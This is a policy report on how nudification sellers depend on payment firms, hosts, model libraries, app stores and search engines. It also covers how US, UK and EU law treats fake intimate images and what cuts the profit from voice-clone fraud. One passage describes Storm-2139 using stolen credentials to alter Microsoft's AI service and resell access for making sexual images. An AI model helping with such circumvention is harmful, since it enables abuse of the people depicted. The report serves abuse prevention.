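Repeated action by several providers would hurt sellers more, as it did sellers of counterfeit software. Many sites also share equipment, which would make them easier to shut down. Ten of the sites used a single Vercel server address, so one well-documented report could bring them all down. Moving is also harder for a site with a large archive to lose, such as MrDeepFakes, which closed after a supplier withdrew and it lost data.

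Namecheap registered about 36% of the addresses, while GoDaddy and Cloudflare registered about 12% each. If a registrar suspends a seller's address, he can easily register a new one with a competitor, but he can't take his regular customers with him. Just over half of the visits to the ten busiest sites are direct, so a suspension could cost a seller much more than a new address does.

Google let customers sign in with their Google accounts on 53 of the 85 sites in Indicator's audit. If Google stopped, sellers could ask for an email address and password instead. A few customers might give up, but nobody has measured how many.

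### Civitai and its card processor

Civitai, a model library, is the clearest case of payment companies changing a supplier's behaviour. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (Wagner and Cetinic, 2025) found that by January 2025 it hosted 33,804 adapters made to reproduce real people, about 15% of all its adapters. Wagner and Cetinic identified 8,243 of these people. Actors were the largest group, followed among women by adult performers.

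Civitai earned money from memberships and from Buzz, a currency that users spend to generate images. It gave in to payment companies in stages. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* reports that Civitai first banned several kinds of fetish content, stopped users from earning money from real people's likenesses and made content with those likenesses harder to find.

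Civitai still lost its card processor. According to 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*, the company announced that it would pause card payments from 23 May 2025, after which users could no longer buy Buzz or start a membership. Civitai announced on 22 May, in *Policy Update* (2025), that it was removing all models and images of real people. It said it had to finish this within the week to continue talks with specialist payment firms.

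Payment pressure was only part of the cause. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* notes that the company also cited new legislation in the United States and Europe, though those laws don't explain why Civitai had to finish that particular week.

Civitai was unusually vulnerable to pressure from payment companies. It had a well-known investor, a public reputation and many users making harmless pictures, so it needed a payment firm that would deal with it openly. An anonymous nudification site has much less to lose and can conceal its identity by using an intermediary. Payment companies may therefore have more power over the respectable businesses that supply abusers than over the worst sellers.

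### Where the models went

Users soon re-uploaded some of the banned models elsewhere. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* found over 5,000 of them on Hugging Face, about 15% of the number that Wagner and Cetinic had counted on Civitai in January.

The ban did not eliminate the other 85%, because, as Wagner and Cetinic point out, people still have copies on their own computers and can share them privately. The 5,000 may also include the most popular models. But a beginner can't find a model that is only on a stranger's hard drive, so the ban probably reduced access more than it reduced the number of copies.

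*It Takes a Forum* (Medeiros, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) examined 282,154 comments from a recurring 4chan thread about making synthetic intimate imagery, looking for effects of the ban. The researchers used software to label mentions of models, adapters, guides and file-sharing services. These mentions rose briefly in July and August 2025, which the researchers interpret as possible displacement from Civitai.

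The evidence that the ban caused the brief rise in activity is thin. The data begin on 9 June, more than two weeks after the ban, so they can't show whether July was busier than April. They also cover only 22 days of June, so July's total would be higher even if daily activity had not changed. The rise could also have had other causes, such as a popular new model.

Civitai's ban made abuse harder for one user but didn't prevent it. He complained in a post that people now had to make new celebrity adapters privately. He was downloading an adapter of one female celebrity but couldn't find any for two others.

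The forum was a poor replacement for the library in other ways. Its guides linked to 156 adapters of 141 female celebrities, while Civitai had tens of thousands of adapters before the ban. The researchers counted replies fulfilling only 62 of 17,702 requests for images. The real number is probably higher, because their software misses some replies and users also trade in private groups. Still, people who can't make the images themselves will usually get nothing by asking there.

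Some people who can't find a ready-made model respond by learning. Of the 71 named users who began posting images during the study, 40 had previously interacted with members who share instructions and tools. Named users wrote only about 4% of the comments, so they may not be typical, and those who already wanted to learn would seek out teachers. But these cases show how a person may gain the skill to make his own model, at which point libraries and payment companies can't stop him.

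The ban also protects celebrities and influencers better than it protects Peter's colleague. It makes models of them harder to get, but a nudification service needs only one photograph of her and no adapter trained on her face.

### App stores

Apple and Google removed dozens of nudification apps after the Tech Transparency Project's report in January 2026. In March, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue searched both stores with words sellers commonly use to advertise such apps and still found many. When it repeated the searches in June, it found none.

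The institute concludes that both stores had acted against apps that openly advertise undressing people. Such apps may remain available even when a search finds none, because a store can block a search term and a developer can rewrite a description. Apps sold as photo editors or face-swappers may still be able to undress people, and a store can discover that only by testing them.

Apple's store is a strong chokepoint for someone who sells an iPhone app, because he has few other ways to reach iPhone users. But he can put the same tool on a website, which works on any phone. Without the store, he would lose the customers who find apps by browsing and the reassurance that comes from Apple's approval.

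An app store has more influence over companies with large lawful businesses. Ding and colleagues cite an NBC News report from April 2026 that Apple had threatened to remove Grok over sexualised deepfakes. xAI can't replace its iPhone customers as easily as a nudification site can replace its host. The threat's effect is hard to judge because regulators in several countries were pressing xAI and X at the same time.

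### Search engines

Unpaid search results bring in a quarter of the visits to the ten busiest nudification sites, or about 40 million visits in three months. Sellers have no real substitute for Google for reaching new customers. Regular customers already know the address, so removing a site from search results would reduce its traffic gradually.

Search engines also lead people to the finished images. Ding and colleagues describe an audit in which the independent researcher Genevieve Oh searched for 100 public figures. When she added "deepfake" to a name, a site with sexual deepfakes appeared on the first page of results 99.69% of the time.

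In a 2025 letter, 47 attorneys general asked Google, Microsoft and Yahoo to steer users away from such material and show warnings. In a 2026 study, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue still found nudification apps on the first page of all three companies' search results. Many of the top results were articles listing the best apps, some on unrelated websites, including one about crochet. A search engine that removed only the sellers' own sites would leave these lists in place. Finding and demoting the lists takes more work, but sellers can't easily force a search engine to rank them highly again.

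### Advertising and referral rewards

Advertising platforms are easier for sellers to replace. The institute found that advertisers posted identical ads for one tool over 600 times on Facebook and Instagram between April and July 2025. Meta, which owns both, removed some of them, but others appear to have run for months. Some of the ads ran before Meta announced action against nudification apps that June. When Meta closes a page, the advertiser can open another with the same text and a new profile picture.

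Changing what promoters earn may reduce the promotion of nudification apps more than closing their accounts would. Medeiros and colleagues examined six Reddit forums about sexual AI content and found 3,683 posts and comments that mentioned a commercial nudification app. Two thirds included a referral link, which typically earns the poster free credits. Most promoters were active only briefly, posting referral links an average of 2.4 times each, so banning them one by one would achieve little.

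One app dominated these discussions until October 2025, when its operator gave itself the right to end rewards and remove credits from users' accounts. Mentions of the app then fell sharply, and many of those that remained were complaints about lost credits. This suggests that much of the promotion comes from people who stop when they are no longer rewarded, although the evidence covers only one app and some users moved to competitors.

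No outside company caused that change, but outsiders could try to force the same change on other sellers, some of which run their affiliate programmes on software that ordinary online shops use. If the software companies closed those accounts, sellers would have to find or build another way to track who is owed a commission. Sellers could recover from this, but affiliates who went unpaid in the meantime would have little reason to keep promoting them.

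### Who else gets cut off

The same measures can harm people who have done nothing wrong. Banks already treat pornography as a high-risk business, and many refuse it entirely. If a scandal makes a payment company more cautious, dropping all sexual content is cheaper than checking who has consented. Performers who sell pictures of themselves then lose their income because other people make fake pictures without consent.

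Civitai's rules were broad in this way. The fetish ban covered fictional content with no real victim. The ban on real people covered harmless pictures as well as sexual ones, apparently even a user's portrait of himself. Civitai already had a narrower rule against sexual images of real people on its own site, but it couldn't control what people did with a model after downloading it. A broad ban is therefore easier to defend for models than for finished images, though it still burdens satirists and portrait artists.

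Payment processors can also fail to enforce strict rules. 404 Media found that Stripe banned all "adult content and services" but continued to do business with Civitai and Mage, another AI image site. Stripe could close a lawful sex worker's account under that policy while still serving a company whose tools people used for abuse.

A more basic objection is that private companies decide who may do business. A payment company can close an account under its own contract without hearing both sides, as a court must. When attorneys general write to such companies, they may get a seller cut off without proving anything. Officials could use the same method against a lawful business they dislike, such as a publisher of erotica or a controversial newspaper.

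This is a good reason to demand better procedures, but not to keep serving sites that openly offer to undress "any woman". The complaints about counterfeit goods offer a partial model, because a test purchase showed both what the seller was offering and which account received the money. Payment companies could add a written explanation and a chance to appeal, and limit the rule to services that make sexual images of people without their consent.

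Someone would have to make the purchases, and a woman depicted in a fake nude usually lacks the money and commercial motive that the software manufacturer had. For ethical reasons, researchers at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue decided against paying the operators. A police unit or a regulator could do it instead, and would only need to buy credits to identify the account, without uploading anyone's photograph.

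Nobody has measured how long nudification sellers take to replace each supplier, so the ratings below are rough estimates. They assume a supplier acts against specific sellers or content, and the last column notes where a broader ban would do much more harm.

| Supplier | Dependence | Ease of replacement | Cost to lawful users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card networks and processors | Probably high, though often through an intermediary | Hard for a merchant account, easier through an intermediary | Low with test purchases, high if they drop all sexual businesses |
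| Cryptocurrency intermediaries that accept cards | High among the busier sites | Unclear | Low to moderate |
| Telegram and its Stars | High for bots, low for most websites | Moderate, since some customers will not use cryptocurrency | Low |
| Cloudflare and Vercel | High, at almost three quarters of sites | Easy | Low, unless they begin to judge lawful content |
| Domain registrars | High, with Namecheap at 36% | Easy to get a new address, harder to keep regular customers | Low |
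| Model libraries | High for beginners who want a ready-made model, low for experts | Moderate, since copies survive but are harder to find | Moderate to high under a ban on all real people |
| App stores | High for apps, none for websites | Hard for apps, though a website can replace some sales | Low for apps that advertise undressing, higher for general photo editors |
| Search engines | Moderate, at a quarter of visits to the busiest sites | Hard for reaching new customers | Low, if news and help for victims stay visible |
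| Advertising and social media | Moderate, and probably higher than traffic figures suggest | Easy, with new accounts | Low |

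## Who the law holds responsible: users, sellers, toolmakers and platforms

An app store or hosting company can drop a nudification service, but it may decide that doing so isn't worth the effort. A law can require it to act. Legislators first have to decide whose conduct to punish, because several people usually contribute to one fake nude.

Suppose Peter uses a website to make a fake nude of his colleague and posts it on a social network. The website's operator supplied the tool. A hosting company may have kept serving the operator after learning what the site was for, and the social network may ignore the colleague's request to delete the picture. A country can outlaw any one of these five acts and leave the other four legal.

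| Act | United States | England and Wales | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making the image | No specific federal crime if it shows an adult | Crime to create or request one since February 2026 | Banned for professional users of AI since December 2026 |
| Sharing it | Federal crime since May 2025 | Crime since 2024 | National law, which a directive requires every member state to have by June 2027 |
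| Supplying the tool | No specific federal crime | Crime since June 2026 | Banned since December 2026 |
| Knowingly serving the supplier | Covered by a Californian law since January 2026 | Hosts risk prosecution if they know about a tool and leave it up | Not part of the ban |
| Failing to remove the image | 48-hour limit since May 2026 | 48-hour limit in a 2026 Act | Platforms must act on reports, with no fixed limit |

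### Making and sharing

US Congress' *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) focuses on sharing. It makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish a "digital forgery", a fake intimate image of an identifiable person, without their consent. If the victim is an adult, prosecutors must also show that the publication harmed her or was meant to. The Act doesn't apply if the picture is a matter of public concern, or if she had voluntarily exposed what it shows in a public or commercial setting. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the victim is a child. Threatening to publish a forgery of an adult in order to blackmail or distress her carries up to 18 months.

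Peter commits no crime under this Act if he keeps the picture to himself. He might also avoid liability if the picture is unconvincing, because the Act covers only forgeries that a reasonable person could not distinguish from an authentic image. This condition protects obvious satire, but it also excludes crude fakes that can still humiliate the victim. Fewer fakes should fall outside the Act for this reason as image generators improve.

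In England and Wales, Peter can break the law before anyone else sees the picture. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Provisions regarding intimate image-related offences in Data (Use and Access) Act*, it became an offence on 6 February 2026 to create a fake intimate image of an adult without consent, and a separate offence to request one. The law firm Mills & Reeve asks whether people who used Grok "created" the images themselves, since they only typed a sentence and the software generated the images. The second offence makes this question less important, because it applies to anyone who intentionally requests such an image without the person's consent and without reasonably believing that the person consents.

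Under that wording, a request can be a crime even if nobody fulfils it. A user whose request a chatbot refuses may therefore already have committed an offence, and the chatbot's developer has a record of the request. Without such records, police would rarely hear about an image that nobody has shared, so the offence of making one will probably be used mostly against people who also shared it.

The European Union's ban on using AI to make such images applies to "deployers" of AI systems, a term that, under the EU's AI Act, excludes people acting in a personal, non-professional capacity. The ban therefore does not apply to Peter, but it would cover a company that makes fake nudes to order.

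### Supplying the tool

On 29 June 2026, Britain made it a crime to make, adapt, supply or offer to supply a "thing" for use in generating fake intimate images, under section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*. A thing can be a program, a file or an online service, so the offence can cover someone who fine-tunes a model as well as someone who runs a website for generating the images. The maximum sentence is three years. Directors and managers are personally guilty if their company commits the offence with their consent or connivance.

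Prosecutors have to show that a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would think the supplier was providing the thing for this use. They don't have to prove what he privately intended. If a site advertises that it can undress "any woman", the advertisement more or less proves their case. The supplier can still avoid conviction by proving that he took all reasonable steps to prevent people from making images without the subject's consent.

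The offence also applies to British citizens and companies that act abroad, so it could cover the English company behind one of the busiest nudification services. An anonymous operator with no British connection faces a much lower risk of prosecution unless he travels or another country cooperates.

Section 72 of the same Act sets a maximum sentence of five years in prison for supplying a tool for making child sexual abuse images, and it also makes possessing such a tool an offence. As of July 2026, the government had not yet set a date for the section to take effect.

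The EU chose a product ban with heavy fines. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act in July to ban AI systems that generate or manipulate child sexual abuse material, or realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent. The ban has applied since 2 December, as the European Commission announced that day. In *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026), Jarovsky, who writes about AI law, gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. According to Euronews (2026), national authorities can also take a product off the EU market, and the rules cover foreign developers who offer their services to Europeans.

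The EU rules prohibit developers from selling a system intended for making the banned material. They also prohibit selling a system that foreseeably and reproducibly makes it, if it lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. This second rule applies to ordinary AI companies, and it effectively makes refusals and filters one way to comply with the law rather than just a company policy. The regulation's introduction lists refusal training, output filters and data cleaning among the measures a developer could use.

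The EU ban leaves out realistic pictures of partly dressed people if their intimate parts are not visible and they are not engaged in sexual activity. Most of the bikini pictures that Grok made in January, in the scandal that prompted much of the public anger, would probably be legal under it. In Britain, Mills & Reeve think many of the images from that episode would count as intimate.

The United States has no federal law specifically against supplying a nudification tool. California's AB 621, which took effect in January 2026, allows lawsuits against people who knowingly facilitate the making of sexual deepfakes. Like other state laws, it works best against companies that have an office, customers or money in the state.

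### A photo editor that can undress people

A website called something like "undress her" is easy to judge under any of these laws, but a general photo editor is harder. An app with five million users might advertise new backgrounds and virtual outfits and never mention nudity, yet still remove a woman's clothes if someone uploads a photograph of her and asks it to.

In Britain, the developer's liability depends on how a reasonable person would view the circumstances. According to Parallel Parliament's *Social Media* (2026), Baroness Lloyd, a government minister, told the House of Lords in January 2026 that the planned offence would cover only tools designed specifically to make intimate images, not general-purpose AI. But the Act that Parliament passed contains no exemption for general-purpose tools. Two other ministers wrote in *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies*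 (2026) that the offence would cover "all intimate image generators", whether or not people used them with consent.

The innocent advertising would probably protect the developer at first. But suppose researchers send him proof that the app undresses people, and a tenth of the requests in his own records are attempts to do this. If he keeps the feature because those customers pay well, a jury could reasonably conclude that he is now supplying the app for that use. His defence would also be weak, because he didn't take the reasonable step of blocking the most obvious requests.

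The EU rule is clearer. After the Grok scandal, developers cannot plausibly claim that they could not foresee people asking an image editor to undress women. If an editor repeatedly fulfils such requests, its developer needs adequate safeguards, whatever the advertisements promise. One accidental nude would not be enough to trigger this requirement. Other users who edit their holiday photographs with the app would not be breaking the ban, even if the developer had neglected its duties.

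The editor could operate as before under the TAKE IT DOWN Act because it returns each picture privately to the customer. It doesn't publish the images, and it isn't primarily a forum for other people's posts. If the developer added a public gallery, he might have to remove fake nudes from it on request, but he could still produce them.

An app store's legal position depends on the developer's. In Britain, a company that stores a tool for someone else is safe from prosecution if it didn't know what the tool was and removes it promptly once it finds out. A store could learn this from a report such as the Tech Transparency Project's, but only if the photo editor legally counts as a generator of intimate images.

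### Companies that keep serving the supplier

The British exemption also protects hosting companies and internet providers that merely carry traffic. It does not mention payment companies. Because these companies don't supply the tool, prosecutors would probably have to charge them under the general law against helping someone commit a crime, and prove that the company knew enough about its customer.

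California's AB 621 deals with these companies more directly. Someone can send evidence to a company whose service helps a sexual-deepfake business operate, and if the company is still providing the service 30 days later, the law presumes that it is knowingly helping. This gives hosts and payment companies a good reason to read complaints they could previously ignore with little risk. But waiting for a court to decide whether a complaint is right also becomes risky, so they may close the accounts of some lawful businesses.

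Thirty days gives a site plenty of time to change hosts, so the rule should matter more for payment companies. A payment company that served 20 nudification sites could face 20 claims after well-documented complaints.

### Removing the image

The duty to remove images took effect in the United States on 19 May 2026. Platforms must give people a way to report intimate images of themselves that were published without their consent. Once a platform receives a valid removal request, it has 48 hours to remove the image and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The request must include a signature, enough information to locate the image, contact details, and a statement that the person believes in good faith that they didn't consent to its publication.

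The Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2026), the US consumer protection agency, enforces the duty and has opened a website for complaints about platforms that ignore it. In the week before the deadline, it sent reminders to companies including Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, TikTok and X, according to ABA Journal's *FTC warns companies to comply with Take It Down Act* (2026). A day after the deadline, it warned 12 websites that offer nudification. JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 ‘nudify’ websites to comply* (2026) reports that the sites risked penalties of up to $53,088 per violation. At that rate, ignoring 100 valid requests could cost a company $5.3 million.

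In these first letters, the FTC warned the sites but said it had not formally determined that they had broken the law. One of its objections was that they gave people no way to request the removal of intimate images from the site. An operator could meet that objection by adding a request form. The Act would still let him sell fake nudes, and he might have few images to remove because most of his customers download their pictures.

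Some nudification sites may not be "covered platforms". The term covers sites that primarily host users' material, and those that publish or make available intimate images without consent as a regular part of their business. The FTC apparently thinks the second group includes nudification services, but an operator could argue that he makes each picture for a single customer and publishes nothing. IAPP's *Take It Down Act*, an article from an association of privacy professionals, notes similar uncertainty about how broadly the FTC will interpret "service" for larger companies.

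The removal rule also creates a risk for lawful speech. A platform that deletes a legal picture in good faith is protected, while one that wrongly keeps a picture up can be fined. This makes deletion the safer choice for a platform when someone complains about a news photograph or a consenting performer's video, and the Act sets no penalty of its own for false requests. However, victims can't wait months for a hearing while copies of a fake nude spread, and any procedure fast enough to help them will sometimes remove the wrong thing. A quick appeal after removal would help, but the Act does not require one.

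Britain's version also has a 48-hour limit but covers more. According to the UK government, platforms must use proportionate systems to remove reported images and any that are "substantially the same", so cropping a picture should not get around the rule. Osborne Clarke's *Online Safety* adds that the duty extends to search services, and that people can be criminally liable if a company defies an Ofcom decision about intimate images. DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) notes that only some parts of the Act took effect on 29 June, so these duties may not have started at the same time as the offence of supplying a tool.

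### Who the lawsuits reached

Most of the well-known cases against this trade relied on older laws. In August 2024 San Francisco's City Attorney, David Chiu, sued the operators of 16 nudification sites under California's law against unfair business practices. The sites had received more than 200 million visits in the previous six months. By June 2025, ten of them had gone offline or become inaccessible from California. One American company, Briver, settled for $100,000 and accepted a permanent ban on running such sites.

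This was a good result for a city's lawyers, but their authority is limited. Some defendants were based in Estonia and Britain, and an operator who blocks visitors from California can keep serving everyone else. The settlement was also small. At 31 cents an image, a busy site could bring in $100,000 by selling about 323,000 fake nudes.

Meta sued Joy Timeline HK, the company behind the CrushAI apps, in Hong Kong in June 2025. The company had repeatedly got its advertisements past Meta's reviewers, and Meta asked the court to stop it from advertising on Meta's platforms. Suing in the company's home jurisdiction made it more likely that an order could be enforced. But even a complete victory would have left CrushAI free to operate and to advertise elsewhere. The suit also concerned a single seller, and Indicator was still finding thousands of advertisements for nudification services on Meta's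 platforms in 2026.

In December 2024 Microsoft sued a group it calls Storm-2139 in a federal court in Virginia. Members had used stolen customer credentials to get into Microsoft's AI service, altered what the service would do, and resold access to it along with instructions for making sexual images of celebrities and others. The court let Microsoft seize a website central to the operation. In February 2025 Microsoft named four alleged members, who lived in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam, and said it had also identified two people in the United States.

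This particular business was easy to disrupt because Microsoft could cancel the stolen credentials and take over the website without having anyone arrested. A civil court in Virginia has much less power over a developer in Iran, who still knows how the software works. Microsoft said it would refer the members to law enforcement in the United States and abroad.

The guarantee marketplaces that serve fraudsters are harder to sue, and governments have mostly targeted their access to money. In May 2025 the US Treasury's financial crime unit, FinCEN, identified the Huione Group, the Cambodian conglomerate behind Huione Guarantee, as a "primary money laundering concern". FinCEN estimated that the group had laundered at least $4 billion since August 2021. In October a final rule barred US banks from keeping accounts that serve the group, even indirectly through a foreign bank.

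Telegram removed Huione Guarantee's channels on 13 May, less than two weeks after FinCEN's announcement and five months before the final rule. The announcement may have encouraged Telegram to act, but the marketplace had already closed when FinCEN issued the rule. The rule could still hurt the group's other businesses. They needed banks more than the marketplace did, since the marketplace was paid in USDT.

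Britain imposed sanctions on Xinbi Guarantee in 2026, freezing any assets it has in the country and forbidding British people and companies to deal with it. The sanctions cannot close a group on Telegram or stop a payment between two cryptocurrency accounts abroad. They mainly affect exchanges and other companies that must now avoid Xinbi's money to keep doing business in Britain. None of these measures specifically targeted the AI sellers, though both marketplaces hosted them.

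### Should developers and libraries be liable?

Lawmakers mostly agree that someone who sells fake nudes should be liable. They disagree about whether liability should extend to companies that train general models or host other people's versions of them.

One argument for holding developers liable is that they can limit the harm with less effort than victims can. A developer can filter its training data or block undressing requests once, while thousands of victims would otherwise have to find each picture and ask for its removal. The developer also profits from releasing the model and can spread the cost of safeguards over all its customers, whereas a victim can't insure herself against a colleague using her photograph to make such a picture.

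Baroness Kidron made a similar argument in the House of Lords in March 2026. She wanted to require online services to assess the risk that people would use them to make child sexual abuse images. She said the existing proposal covered only files that somebody had created deliberately and exclusively for that purpose. A company could release a general model that was very good at making such images and have no duty even to check for that risk. She thought it unacceptable to release a product without any responsibility for the harm it causes.

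Her amendment lost by 145 votes to 121, according to Parallel Parliament (2026), a website that republishes British parliamentary debates. Lord Davies, for the opposition, supported the aim but asked what standard the assessments must meet and how that standard could be consistent for companies of very different sizes. Lord Hanson, for the government, argued that the duty would duplicate other rules and create legal uncertainty. The government preferred to extend the Online Safety Act to more AI chatbots, and its factsheet on the Act lists a power to do this. Kidron replied that officials had told her the change would cover only chatbots, not the models behind them.

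Liability would also stop developers from excusing weak safeguards by arguing that users could go to a competitor. The EU rule requires developers to have adequate safeguards regardless.

The main argument against holding developers liable is that they can't control what people do with a model once they have downloaded it. Making developers fully responsible for users' changes to a model would amount to banning open-weight image models, including for people who use them harmlessly.

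The EU tries to avoid this by limiting what it expects. Safeguards must withstand foreseeable attempts to bypass them "without significant technical modification", and regulators should consider whether the developer released the model openly. But it is hard to decide what counts as significant. Training a new adapter on hundreds of pictures surely does. Loading someone else's adapter may take a beginner two minutes, and it is the more common way to turn a harmless model into an abusive one. If loading an adapter counts as significant, developers of open-weight models have little to fear from the rule. If it doesn't, they may have to make their models resist tampering that researchers don't yet know how to prevent.

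The Commission may settle this in its guidelines, but the draft is open for comment until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026). Companies therefore had to obey the ban before knowing exactly how regulators would interpret it.

Small developers have more reason to worry than large ones. If testing a model and building filters cost €50,000, Google could easily pay, but a student who publishes a model for free would probably give up. The AI Act caps fines for small companies at the lower of its two maximums, so a firm with a turnover of €1 million risks at most €70,000 instead of €35 million. The British offence has no such rule for small developers, though a court might expect fewer "reasonable steps" from a student than from Google.

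A developer who tests whether a model can make child abuse images may commit a crime if the model produces them. Britain and the EU have both made exceptions for this kind of testing. Britain's exception covers people the government has authorised, and a large company will find it easier to get authorisation than a hobbyist will.

Model libraries have a weaker excuse than developers because they still control the files. They can't inspect every upload in advance, and making them liable for anything a user posts would push them to delete lawful models of artists, politicians and adult performers who had agreed. But once someone reports an adapter made to produce nudes of a particular woman, the library can easily remove it. Britain's rule, which protects a host until it knows about the illegal material and then requires prompt removal, seems about right here. It works less well for an adapter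 that only reproduces a woman's face, because a user can combine it with a separate pornographic model, and neither file looks like a nudification tool by itself.

Free speech is a more serious objection to banning tools than to punishing people who share the images. People use image generators for satire, nude art and pornography with consenting performers, and a developer facing prison or a large fine may block all of it to be safe. To limit this, the EU exempted cartoons, nudes of people who don't exist, and images made with explicit consent. Britain's ban on intimate image generators also covers tools that people use with consent, which leaves toolmakers to prove that they did enough to prevent abuse. A performer who wants AI pictures of herself may therefore struggle to find a company willing to make them.

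In the United States, the First Amendment would make a similar ban harder to defend in court, because a law against software with many lawful uses restricts much more speech than one against publishing a harmful fake of a real person. Section 230, the federal law that protects websites from liability for other people's posts, could also help a model library that stores users' uploads. It applies much less clearly to a company whose own model generates the image.

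The digital rights group EDRi argues in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that EU legislators rushed the ban through in a bill meant to simplify the AI Act, although the Act already had a procedure for reviewing its list of banned practices. It also points out that companies can still export systems that are illegal to sell inside the EU. A European company barred from selling a nudification tool in Paris could therefore still sell it in São Paulo.

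## Reducing what fraud pays

A seller of cloned voices may be beyond the reach of any court, but he still needs customers who expect to earn more from a voice than it costs. Economists call this derived demand, meaning that what people will pay for a tool depends on what they can earn with it. Making fraud less profitable therefore reduces what fraudsters will pay for cloned voices. Lower returns also affect fraudsters who clone voices with free software, whom no seller or payment company can cut off.

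### An invented phone scam

Suppose a fraudster pays $100 for a voice-cloning tool and makes 1,000 calls. Ten people each send him $2,000, so he takes $20,000. If banks stopped half of the transfers, he would lose $10,000, whereas doubling the price of the tool would cost him only $100 more.

The fraudster would probably still buy the tool. Suppose only one call in 200 would succeed with an ordinary voice. The tool would then bring in an extra $10,000, or $5,000 if banks stop half of the transfers, and it costs only $100. He will give up only when his takings no longer cover all his costs, the biggest of which is probably the callers' time. The table adds that cost, at $12 a call for human callers and $1 a call for AI.

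| | Takings | Profit with human callers | Profit with AI callers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $20,000 | $7,900 | $18,900 |
| Tool's price doubles | $20,000 | $7,800 | $18,800 |
| Banks stop half of the transfers | $10,000 | Loss of $2,100 | $8,900 |

To make the scam unprofitable, banks need to stop about 40% of the transfers when the callers are human and about 95% when they are AI. Making the scam unprofitable will therefore get harder as AI does more of the fraudsters' work, although every transfer a bank stops still protects a victim.

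### Checking who gets the money

British banks compare the name a customer types with the name on the receiving account, and warn the customer if they differ. The largest banking groups introduced this check from 2020, covering around 90% of transfers, according to *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), a report by the consultancy Frontier Economics for Britain's payments regulator.

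The check should help most when a victim means to pay somebody real, such as her solicitor or her boss, and a criminal gives her the wrong account. In 2020, according to UK Finance, these scams caused over half of the losses to authorised push payment fraud, in which victims send the money themselves. By 2025 their share was just under a quarter, and the losses they caused had fallen by at least a third, from over £210 million to £139 million. Better warnings and public campaigns probably contributed to the fall too.

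The check is much less useful against a fake investment company, because the victim is paying the company she means to pay. Losses to investment, romance, purchase and advance fee scams more than doubled over the same period, to £437 million. Some fraudsters may have switched to scams that the check doesn't catch.

Banks can also look for mule accounts, which criminals use to receive stolen money and pass it on. Some belong to people who lend them out, and criminals open others under false identities, sometimes using deepfakes. UK Finance reported that 12,438 money mules were disrupted in 2025. Its members also shared over 929,000 intelligence records about fraud that year, but it links only £4.9 million in savings to them, or about £5 a record.

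Frontier Economics found that victims' banks and other payment firms recovered only 16% of the value of the claims they had to refund. One reason may be that criminals move the money before firms can warn each other. Sharing warnings in real time would help, but each firm gains little until most others take part, and small firms face high costs. Efforts to make sharing compulsory have stalled.

### Buying time

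Delaying an unusual transfer works best against quick scams, because it gives the victim time to check the story, for example by phoning the grandson the scammer is pretending to be. Several British payment firms now hold risky payments, and some have specialist staff who phone customers to persuade them not to pay. One firm told Frontier Economics that it had introduced holds, new detection models and clearer warnings, and that its losses were about half its own forecast. Nobody can tell how much of the difference came from the holds.

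Bank staff can also call the police when they think a customer is being scammed. In Britain they made 12,034 of these emergency calls in 2025, and UK Finance credits the scheme with preventing £58.8 million in losses, or about £4,900 a call. But some victims can't be persuaded that they're being scammed, like the grandparent in Brookman's testimony who didn't believe the teller.

Payment delays are less effective against long deceptions, because a victim who has trusted someone for six months is unlikely to change their mind overnight. Romance scam victims make an average of 9.7 payments before they realise what is happening, according to UK Finance (2026). Investment scams often start with small payments that don't look unusual.

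Phone companies can block spoofed calls, which display a false number. This makes it harder to pass off a cloned-voice call as one from the victim's bank or boss, but it can't stop a fraudster who calls from an ordinary SIM card. Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026) reports that scams that began by phone or text made up 16% of authorised fraud cases in Britain in the first half of 2026, but 33% of the losses. That works out at about £4,700 a case, compared with £1,300 for scams that began online.

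Phone companies can also help banks decide which payments to delay. If a bank knew that a customer was on a long call with an unknown number while transferring her savings, it would have good reason to delay the payment. British mobile networks have begun sending banks similar signals in real time.

Companies have a simpler defence. An employee who gets an urgent payment request by phone or video hangs up and calls the person back on a number the company already has. The managing director who wired $240,000 to Hungary would probably have discovered the fraud this way. Nobody has to judge whether a voice is real, so the rule works just as well when cloning improves. A company that makes 200 large payments a year would spend about 17 hours on these calls if each took five minutes. But the rule must also cover requests that appear to come from the chief executive, because fraudsters rely on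 employees who are afraid to question the boss.

### Making banks pay

Since October 2024, British payment firms have had to refund most people who are tricked into sending money by domestic bank transfer, up to £85,000 per claim. The victim's firm and the firm that received the money each pay half. Firms can deduct up to £100 and can reject a claim if the customer was too careless. Neither exception applies to customers whose vulnerability made it harder to protect themselves.

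When banks refund a victim, the fraudster still keeps the $2,000 and the banks bear the loss. The refund rule reduces what fraudsters make only by giving banks a reason to stop future transfers. It made the most difference to the firms that receive stolen money, which had generally paid victims nothing. These firms now have a financial reason to catch deepfakes when people open accounts.

Frontier Economics published its evaluation of the rule in July 2026. After seasonal adjustment, the value of scams was about 21% lower in the first year than in April to December 2023, a fall of £73 million a year. The share of losses that victims got back rose from 54% to 65%. The Payment Systems Regulator (2026) puts the share at 88% for the first 18 months, but that excludes claims that firms judged ineligible.

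The rule applied to every firm at once, so the evaluators had no unaffected group for comparison. Their best evidence that the rule caused the fall is that the firms with the worst records improved most. The five that had received the most scam money relative to their size cut that rate by 52% to 94%, while the five that had received the least cut it by 23% at most. But firms with unusually bad figures tend to improve anyway, and some had weak controls and were catching up. Still, several said in interviews that they had invested because they would otherwise have to pay.

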